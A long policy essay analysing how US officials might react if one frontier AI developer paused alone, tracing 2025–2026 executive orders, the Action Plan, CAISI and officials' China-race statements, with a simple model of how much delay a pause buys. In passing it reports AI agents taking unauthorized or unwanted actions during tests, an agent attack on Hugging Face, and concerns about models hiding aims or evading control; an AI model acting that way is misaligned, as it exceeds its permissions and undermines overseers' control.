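# How governments might respond to an AI company's safety pause, and whether its rivals would gain

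## What a safety pause is and how a government could respond

A safety pause is an AI developer's decision to stop training or advancing its most capable models because it judges them unsafe. In practice the term applies to a few companies, called frontier developers, that train models at or near the highest level of capability. Most of the well-known ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are American. A pause is unilateral if one developer stops while its rivals carry on. In a coordinated slowdown, several companies or states agree to develop frontier AI more slowly or to stop for a time. *Coordinated Pausing*, for instance, proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should stop certain work, and that other developers should stop related work once they learn of it.

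People inside the industry have mostly asked for coordination. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they were not yet asking any company to slow down.

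It is much less clear how a government would respond to a company that paused alone. The company would presumably hope that officials take the danger seriously. But officials who see AI as a race with China might worry about losing ground, and give contracts, computing power or political backing to the companies that keep going. No frontier developer has yet halted its main work for months while its rivals continued, so the evidence has to come from related cases, some of which only look like pauses.

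### Pauses, release restrictions and usage limits

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, as it described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

In a release restriction, a developer withholds a finished model from some or all users, by choice or on a government's order, and may keep developing the next one. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability it considered too great for general release. *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic gave access only to selected technology partners so that defenders could get ahead of attackers. Anthropic kept training models, and by that summer users had access to two newer ones, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

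Usage limits are a developer's terms that forbid certain uses of a model it is otherwise willing to sell. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerned limits of this kind, on domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal force. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026) mentions the dispute in summarizing a report by Time magazine.

The difference matters because the three kinds of restraint deprive a government of different things. A usage limit stops an agency from doing something it wants to do now with an existing model. A pause leaves existing models on sale, and the government loses only a future model whose value it can only guess at. Officials who buy software would probably react more mildly to a pause, though those who watch China might react more sharply.

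It is not always clear what counts as a pause. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company cut off its own staff's access to a model that had taken unwanted actions during long tasks. This stopped use of the model but not training. The industry has also settled on a softer word, "pacing", which can mean anything from a slower release to a stopped training run. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's measures and concluded that neither company was stopping.

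### Why a company might stop alone

AI companies have warned for years that their products could be dangerous while continuing to build them, so a listener can reasonably discount the warnings as marketing. Stopping work is harder to discount because the company gives something up. The main argument for a unilateral pause is that it could therefore work as a costly signal.

The theory goes back to the economist Michael Spence, who in 1973 considered an employer unable to observe how able job applicants are. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) gives the result in brief. If education is sufficiently more costly for less able applicants, they will not find it worth acquiring just to pass as able, and the employer can tell the groups apart by their schooling. The same condition applies to a pause. Let *V* be what a company gains if officials believe its warning, *C*ₛ the cost of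 stopping for a sincere company and *C*ᵢ the cost for a bluffing one. Officials can infer sincerity from the halt only if

*C*ₛ < *V* < *C*ᵢ

so that stopping is worth it for the sincere company and not for the bluffer. There is some reason to think the costs differ in the right direction. A company that believes its next model is dangerous gives up a product it did not want to ship, while a bluffer gives up one it thinks is fine. But both would lose customers, staff and investors, and if those losses make up most of the bill, then *C*ₛ and *C*ᵢ are close together and the halt is weak evidence of anything.

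CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals into four kinds. A sender can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, take on an unrecoverable cost at the outset, commit to a cost paid in installments, or pay up front for something that may earn the money back. A pause is mainly the third kind, because the company loses more each week it continues. If the company also announced its conditions for resuming in advance, it would be tying its hands as well.

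A large cost does not prove that a company is pausing for safety. *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, a fictional news report on LessWrong, makes the case that cost shows sincerity. In the story, the company loses some $200 billion, and an analyst concludes that nobody would pay that for publicity. But a skeptic in the same story thinks Anthropic is stopping while ahead in order to lobby for rules that will burden its competitors with heavy compliance work. If officials believed the skeptic, they would conclude that *V* was very large even for a bluffer, and the inequality above would fail.

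A company could also fake a pause. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) recommends looking for signals that a sender can hardly produce unless the underlying facts are true. An announced pause does not qualify by itself, because outsiders cannot easily see whether a company is training a model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) points out that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. Even when a signal is sincere, CSET warns that officials may misread it if they lack the technical context. A company's intentions may also change after it announces a pause. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its adversaries about powerful AI, observes that leaders and their aims change. This applies to company boards as much as to governments.

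Advocates of a pause can cite one encouraging precedent, though it was a restriction on a release rather than a pause. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a three-month halt with outside verification. It notes that after Anthropic withheld Mythos, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute. Commenters on the post were doubtful. One argued that Mythos had shown a specific, easily understood danger, and that a pause over the vaguer prospect of losing control of an AI would not send the same signal. Another thought a company could use such a move only once.

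### The replaceability objection

The standard argument against stopping alone is that others would take the company's place at the frontier. Anthropic adopted this argument as policy in February 2026, when it rewrote earlier safety policies that had committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

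The objection is weaker for a company with a long lead, and Anthropic's policy allows for that. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it commits to delaying development until it can make a strong case for safety or the lead is gone. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

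The basic objection to a pause, that rivals would gain, doesn't depend on government action, since customers, engineers and investors could move to competitors on their own. In its June essay, Anthropic says a lone pause would do little more than change "who the front-runner is". Supporters of a pause are counting on other companies and governments to respond, so the government's reaction helps determine which side is right. The company might get something in exchange for its lost position if officials took its warning seriously, but if they rewarded its rivals, the result would be worse than if the government had stayed out.

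### From a halt to a faster rival

The fear that officials would reward rivals depends heavily on race framing, the habit of describing AI policy as a contest with China in which the faster side wins. In a talk at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, for example, described separate races for innovation, market share and secure supply chains, all part of "a fundamental struggle for the architecture of the 21st century". Someone who thinks this way would see an American company's pause as a problem, whatever its reasons. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that US labs, as well as policymakers, fear a unilateral slowdown would cede the frontier to China.

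Some people dispute the idea that slowing American AI development would help China gain ground. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that it would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable US models to draw on. That argument assumes a slowdown across the whole US industry, so it applies much less to a pause by a single company whose American rivals keep going.

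Redirection of support is a government's shift of contracts, compute, energy, sites or political backing from a company that holds back to companies that continue. For it to leave the rivals further ahead, four things must all happen:

1. Officials read the halt as lost ground.
2. They decide to act on that reading.
3. They have support that they can actually move from one company to another.
4. The support, once moved, speeds the rivals up beyond what they would have managed anyway.

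The chance of the whole sequence is the product of the chances of its parts, each estimated as if the earlier ones had happened. If each of the four parts had a 70 percent chance, the whole sequence would have about a 24 percent chance (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is a useful check on stories in which each event sounds likely.

The evidence is stronger for some steps in this sequence than for others. Many speeches and statements bear on how officials would interpret a pause, but nearly all are about AI competition in general, and they support different conclusions. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), Congressman Josh Gottheimer treated the labs' alarm in the summer of 2026 as a reason for mandatory rules, but also insisted that America must lead in AI. The evidence on whether officials would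 act comes from past federal actions for and against particular AI companies, mostly over matters other than pauses. Budgets and contracts can partly show whether support can move. The hardest step to establish is whether that support would speed up rivals, because this requires knowing what was holding them back. For example, more electricity does not help a company that is short of chips.

### The levers a government holds

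Cancelling a developer's contracts is only one of the measures a government can take. Some measures hurt the company that pauses, some help its rivals, and some do both.

| Lever | Against the company that stops | For its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Cancel them or let them lapse | Award them the work |
| Procurement bans | Shut it out of government work | Nothing direct, though they may inherit the customer |
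| Export controls | Restrict who may use its models | Loosen the limits on theirs |
| Permits and land | Hold up its data centers | Approve theirs faster, or lease them federal sites |
| Energy | Leave its projects waiting for power | Move theirs up the queue |
| Emergency production powers | Order it to accept government work | Put their equipment orders first |
| Public praise or attack | Call it alarmist or disloyal | Endorse them |

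The most severe procurement ban in the United States is the supply-chain risk designation, which bars a supplier from defense work on security grounds. The emergency powers come mainly from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president require companies to put government orders ahead of others.

The US government has already used several of these tools on frontier developers. Patell and Guest cite Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, a small sum next to what Axios calls the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. Export controls had a larger effect. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks in 2026 to comply with them, which CSET calls an unprecedented use of the controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. Both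 restrictions came from an administration committed to winning the AI race.

Some government measures would hurt a company more than others during a pause. The company would have less need for new sites and power while it wasn't training, so losing its place in the queue for them would matter mainly if it planned to resume. It would still be selling its existing models, so procurement bans, export controls and public attacks could still hurt it.

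### Four predictions

The most pessimistic prediction is that officials will see the pause as losing ground and shift support to the companies that continue, which will then pull further ahead.

The government could also leave the company alone. Officials may regret the pause, or hardly notice it, and still see it as a private firm's business decision that needs no response.

Security officials might welcome a pause. Their job is to guard against cyberattacks and weapons, so they might take the halt as a credible warning, particularly if the company showed them what had alarmed it.

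The remaining possibility is a government-run project, in which the state builds the most advanced AI itself or takes control of the companies that do. Officials could start one if they accept that the danger is real but conclude that the work is too important to abandon or to leave to private firms. The company would then have persuaded the government of the danger without getting the slowdown it wanted.

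Agencies within the same government may respond differently to a pause. One could ask the company for its evidence for pausing while another gives the company's contract to a competitor.

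## How US policy turned from AI safety to AI dominance in 2025

The instructions American officials work under partly determine whether they would see an AI company's pause as lost ground. President Trump rewrote most of those instructions in 2025. Some of the new ones changed what agencies had to do or could spend, while others changed only how officials talked about AI, which could still affect how they interpret a pause.

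### What the Biden administration had set up

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists eight principles, the first of which is that AI "must be safe and secure". For Biden, this meant testing systems before they were used. He also wanted American leadership, writing that the speed of progress "compels the United States to lead". The idea that the US had a lead worth defending therefore predated Trump's return to office.

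The order mainly required frontier developers to give the government information. Under the Defense Production Act, Biden directed the Commerce Secretary to require regular reports from any company building, or planning to build, a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a broadly capable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious security risk. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Companies had to report their current and planned training, their protections against theft, and the results of tests in which people tried to draw out dangerous behavior, including self-replication.

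Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. At its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster of that size would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in 10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days. Real training runs use only part of a cluster's capacity, so they would take longer.

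These reports would have helped officials check on a company that announced a pause. Commerce would already have had the company's account of its plans, the locations of its clusters and perhaps the test results that led to the pause. But the reporting section did not give the Secretary power to stop a training run. Biden told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that also housed the AI Safety Institute, to write guidelines for the tests.

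### The January orders

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (CounselStack, notes to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025). Its one-sentence policy section commits the country to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The word "safe" appears only once in the order, in the title of Biden's order.

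The revocation was the bigger legal change, because it removed the instruction behind the reporting duty. In Executive Order 14179, Trump told officials to review what agencies had already done under Biden and to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that conflicted with the new policy or stood in its way. Officials could keep measures that did neither, although Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes the order as an instruction to terminate all of Biden's measures for regulating advanced models. The order, which provided no funding, also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on the government's own use and purchase of AI, and gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

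After January 2025, the Commerce Department would probably have learned of a pause from the company's announcement, and seen the evidence for pausing only if the company chose to share it.

### Vance's speech in Paris

Vice President JD Vance gave the best-known statement of the new policy on February 11, at an international AI summit in Paris. He said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety", The Washington Times (2025) reported.

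Vance's speech did not change any laws or funding. The United States also declined to sign a joint statement that more than 60 nations signed, according to the Associated Press (2025). That refusal is weak evidence of indifference to danger. The blogger thezvi, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, was appalled by the speech but thought the joint statement was worse than nothing because it ignored catastrophic risks.

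Vance's remarks about motives bear more directly on a pause. He said that the companies demanding the most regulation often already lead the market, and urged officials to ask whether such rules would help the public or only the company requesting them. From the New World's *Take JD Vance's AI Speech Literally*, which praises the speech, applies this suspicion to Anthropic by name and to people who had called for a pause in AI research. Thezvi disputes the premise, saying that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had all fought the relevant rules in public and in private. Miles Brundage, in *Emergency blog post*, adds that company leaders kept raising the alarm under this administration even though they had little to gain from it.

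A company that only paused its own work would do fairly well on Vance's test, because it would give up customers to its competitors and ask nothing of them. But if it also called for binding rules on the whole industry, an official who remembered the Paris speech might see the pause as the start of a lobbying campaign.

Vance also warned of what would follow if countries "hold ourselves back" on technologies that might seem dangerous. Thezvi goes too far in reading this as a denial that AI is dangerous at all, since Vance had said he didn't mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window". *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes that line approvingly. Brundage thought Vance might accept light rules aimed at the most extreme risks, but he inferred this from the risks Vance had not dismissed, so the speech is better read as leaving room for such rules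 than as offering them. Brundage was more confident about security, because Vance had spoken directly of protecting AI technology and chips from theft and misuse.

### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised they would no longer limit innovators.

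The announcement included no new legal powers and no budget. The center stayed within NIST and kept the job of testing models for security risks, under voluntary agreements with developers. But the department also asked it to compare American systems with those of adversaries, and to represent the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of its technology.

MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute as a continuation of its core mission. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw it as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and competitiveness.

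MacKenzie's account fits the testing work, which continued. For a company considering a pause, though, the most important change may be the word "demonstrable" in the department's instruction that CAISI focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". If a developer stopped because its model could break into well-defended computer systems, government testers could check that themselves. If it stopped because it suspected the model of hiding its aims, or expected the next one to escape control, it might have little to demonstrate. CAISI could still investigate, because the words "such as" leave the list open, but the developer would have to persuade it to.

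### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI action plan, "Winning the Race", on July 23. CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a set of comments by researchers at a Washington think tank, reproduces the plan's introduction, which describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, compares this to the space race and calls for America to "innovate faster and more comprehensively than our competitors". Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’* quotes an accompanying statement in which Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance.

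Much of this was only language. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025) describes the plan's goals as nonbinding, and its recommendations relied on powers and budgets that agencies already had. The recommendations included finding and repealing rules that slow AI down, and reviewing the Federal Trade Commission's Biden-era investigations for theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". Trump gave some of the plan more force through executive orders issued the same day on AI exports, data-center permits and what the administration called "woke AI" in government (listed on the government's web page *AI Action Plan*).

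The plan gives a reason not to panic if one company pauses. In the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived by AGORA, the White House wrote that the bottleneck in getting the most out of AI "is not necessarily the availability of models". It blamed slow adoption, especially by large, established organizations. If that is right, a pause would do the country little harm at first, because companies and agencies would still be learning to use the models already on sale. But the White House also wrote that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". A long pause by the leading developer would put that at risk unless another American company could take its place.

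### The campaign against state AI laws

The administration also wanted to stop states from regulating AI, but met serious resistance. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules as part of Trump's 2025 budget bill. The Senate's weaker version would only have denied states that regulated AI access to a new $500 million infrastructure fund, according to *Senate Strikes Controversial AI Provision From Big Beautiful Bill*.

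The measure was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican worried about child safety and privacy, negotiated a five-year compromise with exemptions, but the deal collapsed during the final voting, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. On July 1, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure, so states kept their power to regulate AI.

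The vote is mildly encouraging for a company hoping for sympathy in Washington, because a Republican Senate rejected a measure that the president's technology advisers and some of the largest AI companies wanted. But the Republicans who opposed it were worried about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Those concerns are very different from the worry that a developer can't control its AI, so the vote is weak evidence of how senators would respond to a pause.

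Three weeks later, the White House tried to get a similar result through federal funding. Its Action Plan recommended that agencies with discretionary AI funding consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit awards where state rules might make the money less effective. The plan made an exception for "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS noted that the deterrent would depend on how broadly officials interpreted "AI-related" funding.

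Trump went further on December 11 with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies needed freedom from "cumbersome regulation" to win. The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of onerous ones. States on that list would lose access to certain federal broadband funds, as far as the law allowed. Agencies also had to consider putting similar conditions on other grants.

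Trump's order did not itself override any state law. That still required a court ruling, a valid federal rule or an act of Congress. Trump asked his advisers to draft a bill that would leave in place state laws on child safety and on states' own use of AI, along with most state rules on data-center infrastructure.

The order matters for a pause because state governments are the obvious alternative if federal officials ignore a company's warning. Trump gave states a financial reason not to regulate AI. He also told Commerce to look for state laws that unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. But he had the Federal Communications Commission consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, which could restore some of the reporting he had cancelled in January, depending on what it required.

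### What the government kept

Officials could still examine dangerous models after 2025, though they depended more on the developers' cooperation. The dangers that the government listed also changed.

| | Biden's order, 2023 | CAISI announcement, June 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Mandatory reports | Voluntary agreements | Partnership with developers |
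| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Evading human control | Yes | Not listed | Not listed as a danger, but the plan backs research on AI control |
| Self-replication | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

In the plan's passage on research, the White House conceded that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that this makes their behavior hard to predict. The introduction also promised to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks". The plan recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a program on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control, and robustness against inputs designed to mislead a model. The stated reason was that armed forces can't safely rely on systems they can't predict. Still, a developer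 that paused because it did not understand its own model would be describing a problem the administration had already acknowledged.

In biosecurity, the White House even preferred mandatory rules to voluntary promises. It wanted to require federally funded research institutions to use only DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers, and to enforce that requirement.

Export controls remained, but in a different form. Trump had dropped Biden's framework of January 2025, which would have governed access to advanced chips around the world, and Janet Egan of CNAS describes a shift toward promoting American AI abroad. But the plan called for tighter controls on adversaries, including ways to verify where chips are and new limits on components of chipmaking machines. During a pause, an official worried about China could use these controls to try to protect the American lead by slowing Chinese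 companies, without pressing the American company to resume.

### What officials would do on hearing of a halt

None of the 2025 documents includes instructions for how to respond if an American developer pauses voluntarily. Officials would have to work out a response from the general policy, and their answer would depend on which part of the government they worked in.

White House staff would start from the goal of dominance, so a halt at a leading company would look like a loss. But almost all their remedies were for barriers that governments create. If a state law had forced the company to stop, they could refer the law to the new task force, but a voluntary halt would give them no rule to repeal.

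CAISI would have good reason to ask for access to the model. The Action Plan says dangers in American frontier models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon possess, so a model that alarmed its developer enough to pause would be worth studying for defense. The same reasoning could make officials want another American company to continue, because otherwise they would lose early warning of what adversaries might build.

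Officials responsible for permits, federal land and power would mostly continue as before. The plan offers help with these to the industry as a whole, regardless of whether a particular company keeps training. Its condition for selling language models to the government concerns ideological bias, not the pace of development. The plan also leaves the decision whether to release a model openly "fundamentally up to the developer". This applies to publishing models rather than building them, but it suggests some deference to private decisions.

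Given these texts, officials would quite likely see a pause as lost ground, which is the first step toward helping rivals. The texts give much less support for the second step, acting on that view, because they do not order officials to punish the company or move its support elsewhere. Officials who wanted to do so would have to rely on their own discretion.

Officials might also change their minds about the danger. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that a new frontier model had led officials to reconsider the attitude they had shown in Paris, and in June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit advanced models for review before release. Suspicion of the industry's motives lasted longer. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) recounts that Trump called the industry's concerns "a hoax" after Anthropic's chief executive,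 Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026. Sacks, who had by then left his post as the president's AI adviser, said the proposal smacked of "regulatory capture", though he also said he would support a company that decided to slow down by itself.

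## The view that support would move to rivals

Sacks may have been willing to let one company slow down by itself, but in 2026 Trump and several of his officials described the American lead over China as small and easy to lose. If they believe this, they might help a paused company's American competitors fill the gap rather than wait for the company to resume. The company would then lose its position without slowing AI down by much. No official has announced such a plan, but there are reasons to expect one in how the administration has treated milder requests for caution and in what AI companies predict.

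### The order Trump called off

On May 21, 2026, Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity with technology executives present. Banks were worried about how well new models could find flaws in software. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the outgoing Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, had called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about Claude Mythos. The order would have let developers volunteer their most advanced models for government testing, perhaps for up to 90 days before release.

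Trump cancelled the ceremony a few hours before it was due to start. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and everyone else, and that he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, three people had spoken with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning: Sacks, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and Elon Musk, who ran xAI. One source said that Trump "just hates regulation", that Sacks hated the order too, and that it was "just something doomers wanted". ("Doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe.)

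This is probably the best evidence for the pessimistic view. The order was much less demanding than a pause, since it only invited companies to have finished models tested, yet Trump still saw it as a threat to the American lead. A halt of several months at a leading company would presumably worry him more. Two of the people who reached him that night also ran companies that would compete with the one pausing. Axios does not report what either of them told him, but a rival that wanted contracts or political backing would clearly benefit from such access.

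This evidence is limited, because Trump's objection in May may have been partly to the terms. In June, he signed an order with a similar voluntary program, in which companies can submit models 30 days before release. He was also refusing to add a government procedure, which is better evidence of how he would interpret a slowdown than of whether he would spend money or political effort to make up for one.

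### How officials describe the lead

Vance has come closest to discussing a pause directly. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), an essay for the legal publication Lawfare, quotes his warning that if America paused to work on safety, Americans could end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by the People's Republic of China. It also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had ordered the military to build AI into many of its systems and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how well an AI system's aims match those of the people using it. A company that paused because it could not align its next model would be citing the same risk that Hegseth had told the military to accept, and his department is a large potential customer for the company's competitors.

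In June 2026, Sacks said the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and could lose that lead through overregulation, according to Moriarty (2026) in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. In July, Trump said Washington had to be careful with AI safeguards because "whoever wins with AI is going to win", as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The Nvidia Case Exposes a Double Standard in U.S. Export Enforcement* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that people inside the administration and elsewhere had answered that summer's calls for slower development by asking "What about China?" because they feared losing a lead they put at roughly six months.

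Like the policy documents of 2025, these statements are better evidence of how officials would see a pause than of what they would do about it. Sacks was arguing against regulation, and Vance was discussing a pause by the whole country, a much bigger step than a pause by one company. Some officials also sounded open to safety concerns. Two days before Trump cancelled the May order, Vance said the administration was trying to balance safety against innovation. Joseph Alm of the Department of Homeland Security told a security conference in August that the government was not trying to slow the labs down, but added that "you can't make a Terminator factory".

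### What the industry expects

Executives who sell to AI companies and to the government have made the same argument about China. Justin Boitano of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, told Politico that if America slowed down, "the rest of the world isn't going to slow down". Brad Medairy of Booz Allen, a consultancy and defense contractor, said the train had already left the station. Both remarks appear in Captain Compliance's *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing*. Zuckerberg went further, arguing that a policy delaying American releases by even a month could erode the country's leadership.

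All three have something to gain from continued development. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, Booz Allen works for the military, and Meta might gain a paused competitor's customers. But Medairy said he would prefer a global pause, to think more carefully about what the industry is building. He opposed slowing down because he thought adversaries would not do the same, and evidence of danger alone would not resolve that objection.

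The developers who worry most about safety have made a similar argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company held back, its competitors would get there "nearly as fast". He added that if every company in the democratic world stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to enforce a deal that would persuade them to stop.

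Amodei did think that democracies could slow down a little. If they denied autocracies advanced chips and the machines that make them, they would gain a buffer of perhaps a few years, and could use some of it to build AI more carefully, under common rules for all their companies. He accepted the race with China but wanted to stay ahead through export controls, not speed alone. He complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even these controls. By the summer he had signed the call for international efforts to pace development, which suggests that he had become more hopeful about an agreement, or more worried about going without one.

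### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone

The argument about competitors affected a commitment in Anthropic's safety policy. Until Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it set capability levels and promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next one, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators stepped in.

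Anthropic had originally hoped that its own safeguards would help persuade others, and it planned to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to argue that governments and competitors should act as well. In explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) said this had not worked as planned, partly because it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

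Anthropic's other two reasons were that the federal government had turned toward competitiveness and growth, with discussion of safety gaining little traction, and that one company could not build the strongest safeguards alone. For example, researchers at RAND, a policy institute, judged that protecting a model from theft by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

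If Anthropic's own staff cannot agree on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, an official who sees the same test results could reasonably decide that the company is being overcautious, especially since it would be visibly falling behind its rivals over a danger still in dispute.

Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that its current policy still allows it to pause alone, but its firm commitments now depend on its competitors. It promises to delay while it holds a significant lead. It also promises to match its competitors' safety measures, and to delay until it can, if it has strong evidence that all developers of similarly capable models can show they have contained the risk of catastrophe. If rivals are close behind and less careful, it has promised only to consider stopping. Government support for those rivals would also do the most harm in that situation.

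Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe the revision broke Anthropic's commitments, and that some of them now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless. Zvi also asks why other companies should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. After the revision, officials might doubt that a later pause would last, or they might find it more convincing because no rule had forced it.

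That summer, Anthropic temporarily paused its high-risk evaluations and some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, after its models took unauthorized actions during cybersecurity tests. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the company then called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" through which AI labs could slow down together. This fits the revised policy fairly well, since Anthropic was willing to stop part of its work briefly on its own but wanted other labs to join any longer pause.

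### How much time a pause would buy

A simple model, using illustrative numbers rather than forecasts, helps to show when government support would cancel out the benefit of a pause. Suppose the leading company would reach some dangerous capability in 12 months and its closest rival in 15. If the leader pauses immediately for 6 months, it will reach the capability in month 18, three months after the rival. The pause therefore delays the capability by 3 months rather than 6. Pausing for longer than 3 months gains the world no extra time and only puts the leader behind its rival.

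If government support speeds up the rival's work by a fraction *s* from the day of the pause, the rival will need 15 / (1 + *s*) months. A 10 percent speedup gives 15 / 1.1 ≈ 13.6 months, which shrinks the delay to 1.6 months. A 25 percent speedup gives 15 / 1.25 = 12 months, which is exactly when the leader would have arrived without the pause. With any larger speedup, the pause brings the capability forward.

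The general rule is short. Let *L* be the time the leader would have needed without a pause, and *g* the gap between the leader and its rival. The delay disappears when

(*L* + *g*) / (1 + *s*) = *L*, so *s* = *g* / *L*

In the example, the threshold is 3 / 12, or 25 percent. It is lower when the gap is smaller or the goal is further away, because a more distant goal gives the rival longer to benefit from the support.

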